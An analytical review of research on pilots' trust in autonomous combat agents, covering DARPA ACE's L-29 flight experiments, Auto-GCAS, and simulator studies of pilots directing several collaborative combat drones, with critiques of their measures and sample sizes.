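The Iowa laboratory's L-29s are jet trainers nearly 60 years old. *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner to prepare* (Kohler, 2024) lists the laboratory's additions, including modern displays, experimental data links and equipment for recording each flight. For ACE, the cockpit sensors also tracked the direction of the pilot's head and eyes. *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, in the Corridor Business Journal, dates test flights for the programme to March 2021. DARPA reported in February 2023 that Air Force test pilots had flown the jets many times.

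ACE did not put an agent in control of a real fighter until December 2022, so a person flew the L-29 in its place. According to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, a safety pilot in the front cockpit moved the controls as the software directed. The evaluation pilot, whose trust the experiment measured, sat in the back and worked on the mission manager task while the aircraft appeared to fly itself. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" experiment and use it to study how people respond to a machine before it is finished.

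### What the evaluation pilots knew

Public descriptions of the flights do not make clear what the researchers told the evaluation pilots. Aerospace Testing International says only that, to someone in the back seat, the AI would appear to be flying. Smith and Schnell write that the agents in their experiment "were simulated to be in control". Neither statement shows whether the pilots believed the AI was in control.

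The evaluation pilots would have been hard to deceive for long, because the crew of a two-seat aircraft normally agree before take-off, and again in the air, on who has the controls. The pilots also came from a small community. Kohler reports that instructors and graduates of the Test Pilot School began using the L-29s for AI research in 2020, and that some instructors took doctorates at the laboratory before returning to teach. Most evaluation pilots therefore probably knew that a person was moving the controls, even if they tried to behave as though the software was doing it.

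A pilot who knew this could judge the agent's tactics, such as when it turned and how it used its speed, but not how it handled the aircraft. A pilot who believed the illusion would have judged both, but would still have known that another pilot on board could step in.

Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who earned his doctorate at the laboratory, said in a talk reported by Corridor Business Journal that pilots who go into a fight with ACE's software switched on are entrusting their lives to it. That describes the fighter ACE was meant to produce, but in the L-29 the evaluation pilot's life depended on the safety pilot. An evaluation pilot who looked down calmly at the mission manager task might have trusted the agent, the safety pilot or both, and researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities using eye tracking.

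The safety pilot also changed the behaviour that was there to be trusted. Agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials moved their controls ten to 50 times a second. Nobody can copy that by hand, so a safety pilot following such an agent would fly a smoother version of its commands, and would presumably soften or refuse dangerous ones. A human intermediary would be most likely to remove the behaviour that tests a pilot's trust most severely, such as the sudden dive that made an engineer sick in the X-62A.

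The safety pilot's presence makes over-trust hard even to define in the L-29. If the agent performed poorly but the safety pilot reliably corrected it, an evaluation pilot who ignored the dogfight could reasonably rely on the two together. Ignoring the dogfight would be dangerous if the evaluation pilot were alone with the agent.

The arrangement still had advantages. The turns were real and strained the pilot's body in the same way whoever commanded them, so findings about attention and workload should carry over to a real agent better than findings about trust. The risk of colliding with a nearby aircraft was real too. A safety pilot can also fly a planned mistake at a safe height and repeat it for the next evaluation pilot, which is difficult with a learned agent that may act differently each time. The public accounts do not mention any planned mistakes.

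Other researchers have studied trust in aircraft that software actually flies, including the light aeroplane in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. Software later flew the L-29s too, and The War Zone reports that in tests with Lockheed Martin the AI sent commands directly to the jets' autopilots. But the Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) says that the battle manager in those tests rode in a different aircraft, an L-39, so the tests did not examine how pilots work while an agent manoeuvres their own jet hard.

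### Nine pilots and nine vignettes

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports the main published experiment. Thomas Schnell directs the Iowa laboratory, and the other two authors worked for Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics. The team argued that earlier research on military trust in automation had mostly covered simulated ground combat, and that most studies had asked people for their opinions afterwards. They wanted to see whether trust could be measured objectively during a live dogfight.

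Nine evaluation pilots took part. The flying consisted of nine vignettes, short scenarios in which an agent nominally controlled the pilot's own aircraft against an adversary. The pilot monitored the agent and did the mission manager task at the same time, while the equipment recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the task. From these records the researchers derived three possible indicators of trust:

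- **Disengagement**, when the pilot took the aircraft away from the agent.
- **The cross-check ratio**, a measure of how much the pilot looked at what the agent was doing.
- **Mental workload**, estimated in real time.

The researchers compared the indicators with conventional questionnaires and concluded that trust could be measured in real time. The paper's abstract reports that the questionnaire results supported the indicators but does not give the strength of the relationship.

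Nine is a small number for such a comparison. If each pilot flew every vignette, the experiment produced 81 fights, but fights flown by the same person are not independent. A pilot who habitually looks outside a lot will do so in all nine. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective sample = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

where *N* is the number of fights, *m* is the number flown by each pilot and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between pilots. With *ρ* at 0.5, the average of 81 fights is only about as informative as that of 16 independent ones.

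Comparing one pilot with another is harder still. With nine pilots, a correlation between an indicator and a questionnaire has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and physiological measures of trust seldom correlate that strongly. A correlation of 0.5 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.87. It is better, with so few people, to compare each pilot's readings in a fight where he trusted the agent with his readings in one where he did not. This is also closer to what a cockpit display would need.

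The Test Pilot School, which funded the research, supplied all nine pilots, and a test pilot's job is to look for faults in new equipment. Pilots from an ordinary squadron might watch the agent less, because they have less practice in doubting new equipment, or more, because they have never flown with anything like it.

### Three indicators and what they miss

Javorsek told Aerospace Testing International that time per disengagement was a major metric for the programme. The X-62A's developers treated disengagements as evidence about the software's reliability, but in the L-29 they served as evidence about the pilot. These uses conflict because a short time between disengagements could result from a bad agent or a wary pilot.

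Suppose two pilots each ride through nine two-minute fights, or 18 minutes in all, and the agent gets into serious trouble in three of them. The first pilot takes over only in those three, which shows well-calibrated trust. The second takes over in one of the three and misses the other two emergencies. Time per disengagement is 6 minutes for the first pilot and 18 for the second, which makes the second look three times as trusting. A third pilot who never took over would have no exact figure, only a lower bound of 18 minutes.

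The cross-check ratio does not depend on such rare events. Pilots use "cross-check" for the habit of moving their eyes regularly between instruments and the outside world. Highland and colleagues apply it to the autonomy, and their abstract names the ratio without setting out a formula. Javorsek's account gives the idea. The researchers could see how much the pilot was checking on the autonomy "by looking outside the window", and compare that with the time spent on the battle management task. The simplest formula that fits his description is:

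cross-check ratio = time spent looking outside / time spent on the mission manager task

In a 120-second fight, for example, a pilot who spends 60 seconds looking outside and 60 on the task has a ratio of 1. A pilot who spends 30 seconds looking outside and 90 on the task has a ratio of 0.33 and, on the simplest reading, trusts the agent more.

The ratio doesn't show when the pilot looked. The 30 seconds could be fifteen two-second glances with six seconds of work after each, or one long stare followed by 90 seconds without a look. Both give a ratio of 0.33, but an opponent has far more time to get behind the second pilot unnoticed. Measuring the longest gap between looks would distinguish the two.

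The measure also treats a look outside as a check on the agent. In a real aircraft, pilots have other reasons to look outside, including their ordinary duty to watch for traffic. They can also check the agent by glancing at the airspeed or a display, and a simple ratio would miss those checks unless the researchers counted them separately.

In live flight, unlike in a simulator on the ground, hard turns make it physically harder for a pilot to look around. At 4 g, a head and helmet that together weigh 6 kilograms feel like 24, and turning to look over a shoulder becomes an effort. A pilot has to twist round to see an opponent behind the aircraft, and so might look outside less just as the agent begins to lose. This would appear in the ratio as an increase in trust.

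Workload is similarly hard to measure in flight. The Iowa laboratory had worked for years on estimating it from the heart's electrical signal, which changes with mental effort. But the heart also responds to g-forces and to the straining that keeps a pilot conscious. A turn that worries the pilot is often a hard turn too, so any heart-based estimate has to separate worry, mental effort and physical strain when all three rise together.

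Highland and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, leaving later research to establish whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. A cross-check ratio of 0.33 might reflect appropriate trust in an agent that rarely loses, but too much trust in one that loses half its fights. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how likely the agent was to succeed at that moment, which SoarTech also needed to know for its three-probability comparison. The L-29 flights showed that researchers could collect these signals during violent manoeuvres, but not that a computer could tell a pilot when to trust the agent less.

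### Trust, overload or complacency

A pilot may stop looking at the dogfight because they trust the agent, because the mission manager task takes all their attention, or because they have become complacent. In research on automation, complacency means checking a system less often than its reliability warrants, usually after it has worked well for a long time. A battle manager would need to trust the agent without becoming overloaded or complacent, but gaze direction alone can't distinguish these three cases.

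Pearson et al. (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a simulated military convoy, with conflicting advice from a person and an automated tool. Trust in the automation fell as workload rose. If the same happens in a cockpit, an overloaded pilot could look at the agent less while also trusting it less, and the cross-check ratio would wrongly suggest that trust had risen. Choosing a convoy route is very different from riding through a dogfight, so the finding may not apply to pilots, but it is a reason to be cautious about the measure. The study also found that trust in the human adviser rose with perceived risk, which adds to the doubt about the L-29, where the safety pilot was the human alternative.

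Combining the measures helps, as this table suggests:

| Why the pilot looks away | Mission manager task | Workload | If the agent gets into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded trust | Goes well | Moderate | The pilot notices in time |
| Overload | Slows down or goes wrong | High | The pilot notices late or never |
| Complacency | Goes well | Low or moderate | The pilot notices late or never |

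Measures of task performance and workload can identify an overloaded pilot during an uneventful fight. They cannot distinguish a pilot who trusts the agent from one who has become complacent, because both perform well and neither is under strain. The difference appears only when something goes wrong, so an experiment in which the agent always flies competently cannot detect complacency, however many sensors it uses.

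Even with planned failures, nine pilots would not provide much evidence. If each pilot faced one failure and all nine noticed it, the result would support a true detection rate above about 72%, by the method used earlier for Falco's five wins. A detection rate of 72% would be far too low, because an undetected failure in a real fight could kill the pilot.

Complacency also takes time to develop. The pilots in these experiments flew short vignettes while equipment tracked their eyes, and most had been trained to be suspicious, so they were about as alert as a pilot is likely to be. A squadron pilot who has sat through 200 uneventful fights with the same agent may behave differently. Researchers would have to follow the same pilots over months or years to find out.

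### The busiest moments

A single figure for a whole fight does not show how quickly the demands on a pilot change. The two aircraft may spend half a minute apart, regaining speed, and then pass each other in a second or two. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis that Schnell supervised, Thompson (2022) set out to identify which phases of air combat raise or lower a pilot's workload when an agent controls the aircraft.

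The thesis considers causes in the fight, such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions, and causes in the cockpit, such as how many tasks the pilot has and what information the displays show. Its public abstract names these factors but does not report which had the largest effect.

The distinction is useful because engineers can change only one of the groups. If workload depends on the number of tasks, they can hold back a routine message about a distant drone until the pilot has time to read it. If it depends on the distance to the opponent, the pilot will be busiest during close passes whatever the display does, and a battle manager may have to plan for periods of several seconds when nobody directs the drones. Thompson hoped the answer would also help designers choose how the agent should behave. An agent could, for instance, fight more slowly and steadily if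 its passenger worked better that way, though this would probably reduce its chance of winning.

Measuring workload by phase would also improve the study of trust. Even a pilot who trusted the agent completely might sensibly watch closely during each pass, because passes are dangerous, and work undisturbed in between. Averaged over the fight, that pattern could produce the same ratio as glancing up nervously every few seconds.

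### Directing the pilot's attention

Smith and Schnell moved from measuring pilots' attention to changing it. Kyle Smith is an Air Force test pilot who did his doctoral research at the Iowa laboratory, and DARPA partly funded the work through ACE. In their January 2026 paper, they assume that pilots must divide their attention "optimally" between monitoring the autonomy and everything else.

There is no fixed answer to how often a pilot should look. The following figures assume that each look at the dogfight takes two seconds:

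| A look every | Time spent watching the agent | Longest gap between looks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 40% | 3 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 20% | 8 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 10% | 18 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 5% | 38 seconds |

A gap of 38 seconds may be harmless while the aircraft are far apart, but in a close fight the agent could win or lose in less time. A pilot who keeps to a fixed interval will therefore waste attention in quiet periods or miss trouble in busy ones. A system that prompts the pilot at the right moments could in principle do better than any fixed interval.

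Participants in the experiment did non-flying tasks related to the fight during live air combat manoeuvres, with and without an attention calibration system. The researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, overall task performance and trust rose and cognitive workload fell.

The fall in workload is encouraging, because extra cues often raise workload by giving the pilot one more thing to read. Workload may have fallen because pilots no longer had to keep deciding when to look up. Since performance improved as workload fell, it is also less likely that the pilots did better only by trying harder.

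The abstract gives the direction of the three changes but not their sizes, the number of participants or any statistical tests, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is. The order of the flights also matters. If pilots always flew without the system first, they would have had more practice by the time they used it, and practice alone can raise performance and trust and lower workload. Experimenters usually control for this by having half the participants start with each condition.

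It would also help to know which kind of performance improved. A pilot could complete more of the non-flying tasks by checking the agent at better moments, or just by checking it less. A pilot who just checked less would seem to be doing better until the agent made a serious mistake. The most direct test of a system that calibrates attention is whether pilots using it notice more of the agent's failures, or notice them sooner, without doing worse at their other work.

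The rise in trust may reflect pilots' views of the agent alone or of the agent and the attention system together. The agents presumably flew no better when the attention system was on, so greater trust in the agent alone would need some other justification. But if the attention system reliably calls pilots back when they are needed, they have good reason to be more comfortable looking away. They then depend on a second piece of automation, and if it fails silently, nothing will warn them that they have stopped checking.

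The laboratory took two L-29s to Edwards for thirty days in 2024, its first deployment there. One of the projects, Have Fortitude, aimed to develop trust in autonomy and support further ACE objectives. Kohler reports that students used the same aircraft to try touchscreens and a form of helmet tracking called "Rhino Pointing", and that the jets carried cameras to film simulated engagements to help develop future agents. Smith said the team had collected "meaningful data for several research efforts". Have Fortitude may have supplied the data for his 2026 paper, since the funding, aircraft and subject match, but the published accounts do not connect them. The Air Force does not appear to have released separate results.

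### A system that already takes the controls

F-16 pilots in service already fly with software that can take control of the aircraft, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). It protects pilots who have become disoriented or lost consciousness. The system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control. Warnings alone had not solved the problem, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly.

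Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so its designers had to consider what pilots thought of it. The designers followed three principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision came last because pilots would turn off a system that interfered with ordinary flying, and it could not prevent crashes while it was off.

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots about why they trusted or distrusted the system. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, describes the group as 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65, with a median of two and a half years' work on the system. All had flown with it at least once.

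Pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS depended most on the absence of false alarms. To achieve this, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground, pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rate their anxiety. The results gave a "nuisance budget" of 1.5 seconds, meaning that the software had to act within the last 1.5 seconds in which a pull-up could still succeed. Pilots would consider an earlier pull-up a nuisance, and a later one would not prevent a crash. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto-GCAS stepped in no sooner than they would have themselves.

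Three other things helped. The pilots had seen the system work reliably in tests, and its designers intended it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past. Two arrow-shaped marks on the display moved toward each other as the danger grew, so the pilot could see an intervention coming. The system also flew the same manoeuvre that pilots learn in training.

A dogfighting agent offers few of these reassurances. Some of the X-62A's agents made turns that no pilot on board recognised, and SoarTech struggled to predict an agent's next turn for its display. Dogfighting also has no equivalent of the 1.5-second budget. Pilots broadly agree on when an aircraft is about to hit a mountain, but two good pilots may disagree about whether a turn was a mistake, and they may not find out who was right until half a minute later.

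Auto-GCAS also requires much less trust than ACE. It takes control for a few seconds in an emergency the pilot has already failed to handle, and the pilot only has to decide whether to leave it switched on. An ACE pilot would give up control for the whole fight, while still able to fly it, and would then have to attend to something else. Fighter pilots' acceptance of Auto-GCAS shows that they do not object to every machine that takes the controls, but it is not evidence that they would stop watching one.

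The test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that respect for Auto-GCAS's engineers had raised their trust in the system before they flew it, and that a recommendation from another pilot counted for a great deal. Others in the Air Force had resisted it because they believed that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Any such attitudes would already be formed when an evaluation pilot climbed into an L-29. ACE's test pilots, who worked alongside the people developing the technology, may have started with more confidence in it than a squadron would.

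The interviews also have limits, because they relied on pilots' memories and explanations, and on people who had helped develop the system and might favour it. But they raised a form of over-trust that the L-29's sensors were not designed to detect. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes Auto-GCAS will always save the aircraft might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The marks on the display could make this worse by showing exactly how close to the ground the pilot can go.

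A battle manager might make a similar mistake while checking the agent as often as before. Confident that the agent would win any dogfight, the pilot might send the drones too far away to help, or accept a fight better avoided. That over-trust would show up in the pilot's plans, and neither the cross-check ratio nor a heart monitor would detect it.

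## Pilots directing several uncrewed aircraft

In the L-29 experiments, the pilot sat in the aircraft that the agent was nominally flying. Under mosaic warfare, the pilot would also direct drones several miles away. The US Air Force's term for combat drones that fly with crewed fighters and follow their pilots' orders is collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). Researchers have used simulators to study how people manage several drones at once. These experiments resemble the battle manager's job more closely than the dogfights do, but none of them put the pilot in a dogfight at the same time.

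### What changes at a distance

A dogfighting agent's mistake can kill a pilot aboard the same jet, but if the agent is flying a CCA, the pilot loses a drone and perhaps the mission. The software in a CCA may therefore not need to be as reliable. An agent that loses one fight in four would be a terrible choice to fly the pilot's own jet, but it might be acceptable in a cheap drone facing an expensive enemy fighter. A CCA can still kill someone by attacking the wrong target, and the pilot who sent it may not find out until later.

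The pilot also has less information. Evaluation pilots in the L-29 could feel each turn and look out at the opponent, but a pilot directing a distant CCA has to rely on a display and whatever data the link delivers. Counting glances out of the window is therefore a poor way to measure trust in a CCA.

The pilot also cannot take over a CCA's controls. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, contrasted CCAs with the Predator, a drone that a person on the ground flies by stick and throttle. SoarTech's rule for over-trust compared the agent's chance of success with the pilot's own chance of success flying the same aircraft. With a CCA, the pilot's alternatives are instead to send a different drone, change the plan or attack the target personally. A pilot's distrust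 would show in which drone the pilot chooses, how detailed the orders are and how often the pilot checks on it.

Researchers have a method for giving such orders, called play-calling. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes an Air Force system called IMPACT, in which one operator chooses a "play" that states the aim, and software plans how several uncrewed vehicles could achieve it. The operator can change any part of the play during its execution, and the software reassigns the vehicles. One order can replace dozens of control movements. But if the software's plan does not match the operator's aim, the operator may notice only when a vehicle goes somewhere unexpected.

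A simple calculation shows what limits the number of aircraft. Suppose that each one needs *i* seconds of the pilot's attention and can then work alone for *a* seconds, and that other duties take up a share *w* of the pilot's time. Then:

number of aircraft ≤ (1 − *w*) · (*a* + *i*) / *i*

If each order takes the pilot 10 seconds and then lasts for another 50, a pilot with nothing else to do could direct six aircraft. A pilot who also watches a dogfight for two seconds in every five has only 60% of that time left, and could direct three. These figures are optimistic, because two aircraft may need orders at the same moment. Better autonomy raises the limit by making each order last longer, but advice that the pilot has to check lowers it by making each order take longer.

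*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites an analyst who doubts that fighter pilots in combat would have any time for semi-autonomous helpers. It also warns that a pilot hurrying through a list of targets might not notice that the software had wrongly marked a civilian aircraft as hostile.

### What ACE published about larger formations

ACE's technical area on scaling dealt with this problem. Dynetics, one of its two contractors, worked under the name AlphaMosaic. The company's first-phase contract was worth $12.3 million, according to I-Connect007's *Dynetics Awarded DARPA Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Phase 1* (2020). ASDNews' *Dynetics Selected for the 2nd Phase of Darpa's Ace Program* (2022) announced the second-phase contract in February 2022. This was the $2.6 million contract mentioned earlier, and it was to last 16 months.

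The first phase produced a design for software to manage large forces and a demonstration in which AI made some of the selections, according to Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA's AI-centered ACE program selects Dynetics for phase two*. Janes (2022) describes a progression from laboratory simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to flights with people on board. SoarTech, which also had ACE's trust contract, was to supply Dynetics with autonomous behaviours for aircraft on offensive and defensive missions.

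It is unclear whose job AlphaMosaic was meant to support. The Dynetics announcements refer to a single pilot, but the company's chief engineer for ACE told Shephard Media that the second phase would study how "air battle managers", the Air Force's name for its existing specialists, could work with the software. Software that helps a specialist at a console might be too demanding for a pilot in a fighter.

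Most public information about this part of ACE comes from contract announcements and company statements. DARPA and Dynetics do not appear to have published how many people tried the software, how many aircraft each person managed or how well each did. The best evidence on those points comes from researchers outside the programme.

### Four drones or eight

CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, ran two relevant experiments. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier one, in which 28 people used drones to search for survivors of an imaginary tornado in Houston. Eleven had served in the military, and five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each participant completed four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. They set the drones'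 routes on a map, found up to 20 survivors, and used the same drones to deliver food, water or medical supplies.

The totals in this table come from multiplying the published averages per drone by the number of drones:

| Measure | Four drones | Eight drones |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | 1.85 square miles | 3.60 square miles |
| Survivors found | 91% | 83% |
| Times the operator dealt with each drone | 8.6 | 5.4 |
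| Total for all drones | 34 | 43 |
| Deliveries by each drone | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Total deliveries | 15 | 16 |

Doubling the number of drones from four to eight produced only about one extra delivery, probably partly because of the operator. Each drone went about 84 seconds between instructions when there were four, and about 135 seconds when there were eight. On average, participants used only seven of the eight drones for deliveries. But the larger search area also spread the same 20 survivors further apart, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from having more drones to manage. Hartzler and colleagues cite earlier research that put the limit at four drones under active control.

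The software also recommended routes. The quality of its recommendations alternated between good and poor every three minutes, and participants were not told that it would vary. They rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 5 as they worked, which CAE hoped would capture changes that a questionnaire given afterwards would miss.

People who gave higher trust ratings were more likely to accept a recommendation without reading it, but this was rare. Of 841 sets of recommendations, participants read 81% before deciding and accepted only 23 unread. Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between trust and performance on the mission. They thought the work had been easy enough for people to check nearly everything, so trust would have had little effect on performance. A pilot in combat would have less time to check, and the link might be stronger.

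Participants rejected more of the good recommendations when a mission had begun with poor ones. If the same is true of pilots, a pilot who gets bad advice from a CCA early in a battle might disregard its later advice.

### An attack on air defences

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes CAE's second experiment, which moved the task into a simulated F-16 cockpit. The participants were 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each flew the F-16 and used a tablet to direct four CCAs. The mission was to suppress enemy air defences, which means finding and attacking the radars and missile sites that threaten aircraft. ACE's battle manager, by contrast, would leave flying the fighter to software.

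Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five contacts, some real targets and some decoys. The tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score for each contact. Participants were supposed to treat a contact as real and attack it if its score was above 80%. The researchers controlled whether the scores were right. Participants could check a score by opening the data from individual CCAs, and a message after each decision showed whether they had been correct. In half of the missions, some of the fishing boats in the area also turned hostile, and participants had to steer around them.

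On a scale of 1 to 5, participants' average trust rating was 3.82 in missions with mostly accurate scores and 2.37 in missions with mostly inaccurate ones. They also followed the recommendations more often, and identified more contacts correctly, when the scores were accurate. This is encouraging for calibration because it shows that people adjusted to the quality of the advice, though that was to be expected, since the messages told them each time they were wrong.

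The evidence that trust improved performance is weaker. The ratings given during the mission had no significant relationship with performance. Scores on a questionnaire completed after each mission correlated significantly with correct identifications (0.41) and with following recommendations (0.48). The paper's discussion describes both measures as related to performance, which contradicts its results.

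Even the significant correlations may not mean that trust improved performance. If every participant always followed the score, whatever they thought of it, they would get all five contacts right in an accurate mission and rate the system highly. In an inaccurate mission they would get several wrong and rate it poorly. Trust and performance would then be correlated even though trust had not affected anyone's decisions. To show that trust mattered, researchers would have to compare people who trusted the same system to different degrees.

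Scielzo and Lin also concluded that the first few recommendations set a person's trust for the whole mission. This agrees with the tornado experiment, but their study's design makes it hard to confirm. According to the paper's text, the mixed missions had three recommendations of one quality followed by two of the other, so the quality that came first was also the more common. A table gives a different order for two of the missions, but the results fit the text better.

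The experiment reveals little about whether a pilot can cope with four CCAs. The hostile boats were supposed to raise the workload, but higher workload was associated with worse performance in only one of the four missions. Scielzo and Lin suspect that the boats were not demanding enough. The simulator's metal shell also blocked much of the wireless data from the participants' wrist sensors. The researchers found a statistically significant difference in pilots' heart rates around the moments when the pilots learned whether they had been right, but it was only about 7% of the normal variation in the readings, far too small for a display to use.

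Pilots scored higher than the other participants on a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust technology, 3.96 against 3.58 out of 5. DARPA had worried that pilots would be too reluctant to trust software, and this result suggests otherwise, at least for pilots who volunteer for such a study. The pilots in the study were also much older than the other participants, with an average age of 50 against 33. CAE paid for the research, which tested a rating scale the company had helped to develop.

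### One unreliable aircraft among four

A pilot directing several CCAs has to decide whether one aircraft's mistake is a reason to trust the others less. Earlier laboratory research found that an unreliable component lowered people's trust in reliable ones beside it, which researchers call the pull-down effect or contagion effect. If it occurred in a cockpit, one faulty CCA could lead a pilot to stop using three that work properly.

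Joseph Lyons, whose earlier work on Auto-GCAS appeared in the previous section, tested this with Janine Mator and three other researchers in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Dolan (2024) describes the research in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each completed six scenarios in a cockpit simulator while monitoring four CCAs. In four of the scenarios, one CCA made an error.

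Mator and Piper describe the procedure in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides from when the team was still collecting data. The faulty CCA lagged behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out by radio. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one CCA to attack a valuable ground target, so the researchers had a measure of behaviour in addition to the pilots' ratings. The researchers also gave the CCAs different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether this would help pilots tell them apart.

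The unreliable CCA did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, but it required more mental effort than the reliable ones. Pilots reported less effort with CCAs they trusted more. The different names had no apparent effect.

With only 13 pilots, though, the study could have missed a real effect. A simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without a faulty CCA nearby would need a fall in trust of about 0.85 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Each pilot gave several ratings, so the study may have been able to detect a somewhat smaller fall. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that others needed to replicate the finding. The error was also mild. The drone drifted out of position and returned, which gives a pilot much less reason for alarm than an attack on a friendly aircraft.

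The result is also less encouraging if the aircraft can fail for the same reason. Mator and Piper call it ideal for operators to trust each component according to its own reliability, because errors elsewhere in the system would not then bias them. This is right if the faults are unrelated, as when one drone has a damaged sensor. But four CCAs may all run the same software, so a mistake by one is evidence about the rest. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of failing in a certain situation, and that half of all failures come from a software fault shared by every aircraft. Once one has failed, the chance that the next will fail in that situation rises from 5% to more than 50%, so a pilot who trusted the other three as much as before would be trusting them too much.

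The display would have to show pilots what kind of fault had occurred. An aircraft that had lost a sensor might still be useful for another job, but a software fault might make the whole formation unsuitable for a particular attack.

The Air Force Research Laboratory has since studied how pilots choose among CCAs. *Evaluating Pilots' Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025) describes an experiment in which pilots used their own cannon to attack three vehicles while sending four uncrewed aircraft against missile sites. Each pilot flew two 45-minute missions. In one, the four aircraft began with identical fuel and weapons and diverged as the pilot used them; in the other, they differed from the start. Pilots had to remember or look up which aircraft could still do the job, so the experiment tests battle management more fully than rating a drone's reliability does.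 The paper does not report results.

### What aviators say and what they do

Many of these findings depend on people's reports of their own trust. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested whether such reports predict what aviators do (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). Seventeen Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications all at once on a desktop computer. Each completed four trials of about five minutes.

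Automation was available for every task. The aviators could switch it on themselves, and a prompt also suggested it when their performance dropped. The automation was 90% reliable in two trials and 70% reliable in the other two. The aviators answered a questionnaire about their general trust in technology before the trials, and another about this automation after each one.

Aviators with more general trust in technology also reported more trust in the automation. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they used it, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they followed a prompt. The task mattered much more:

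| Task | Trials in which aviators switched on automation unprompted |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 |
| Communications | 25 of 68 |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 |

Aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier. They may have accepted help because they had no time to do the task themselves, which an observer might have mistaken for growing trust. The L-29 measurements of trust are open to the same misinterpretation.

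The automation's reliability made no significant difference to how much the aviators used it. This may have been sensible, although it looks like poor calibration. Using automation for an extra 10% of the time raised the task score by about one point, and if even the 70% reliable version did better than a person doing four tasks at once, the aviators were right to use both versions. But using automation did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation after switching it on. ACE depends on the pilot using the freed attention for something else, and this result suggests that handing over a task may not free much attention.

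The study could have missed a moderate link between stated trust and behaviour, because a correlation across 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The trials were also short, and no one was in danger. In CAE, by contrast, people who reported more trust after a mission had followed more of the recommendations. The difference may be because CAE's participants learned after each decision whether the system had been right, so a bad system lowered both their trust and their use of it. The Army's aviators received no such clear feedback.

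Questionnaires are still useful for finding out what pilots think of a system, but researchers should not use them alone to predict whether pilots will rely on it. This caution applies to much of the earlier evidence, because Highland and colleagues checked their L-29 indicators against questionnaires and SoarTech used questionnaires among the inputs to its trust system. An indicator that agrees with a questionnaire reflects what pilots report, but researchers have to test separately whether it also predicts when pilots will leave an agent alone.

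### Collaborative combat aircraft in 2026

By February 2026 the Air Force was flying two CCA designs with software choosing their tactics. General Atomics' aircraft carried software from RTX, and Anduril's carried software from Shield AI. Helfrich told the Air & Space Forces Association that the RTX software had flown recently and the Shield AI software had flown the day before he spoke. He said both had done what the Air Force expected, but gave no details of the manoeuvres.

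Helfrich expected one pilot to direct four CCAs. He compared the pilot to a quarterback, then said "coach" might be the better word because the pilot calls the plays. CAE and the Air Force researchers also used four in their cockpit experiments. None of those experiments showed that four is the right number in combat, and the capacity calculation above suggests that the right number would depend heavily on how much else the pilot had to do.

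Early in the programme, the pilots who tried the CCA tablet asked to see more and more information. Helfrich thought they wanted to fly the CCAs themselves. After practising in simulation, they asked for less, and they told newcomers that they would not need it all either. Pilots later used the tablet in flight in an F-22. They could also review simulated missions afterwards to see which commands the software had given and what had prompted each one.

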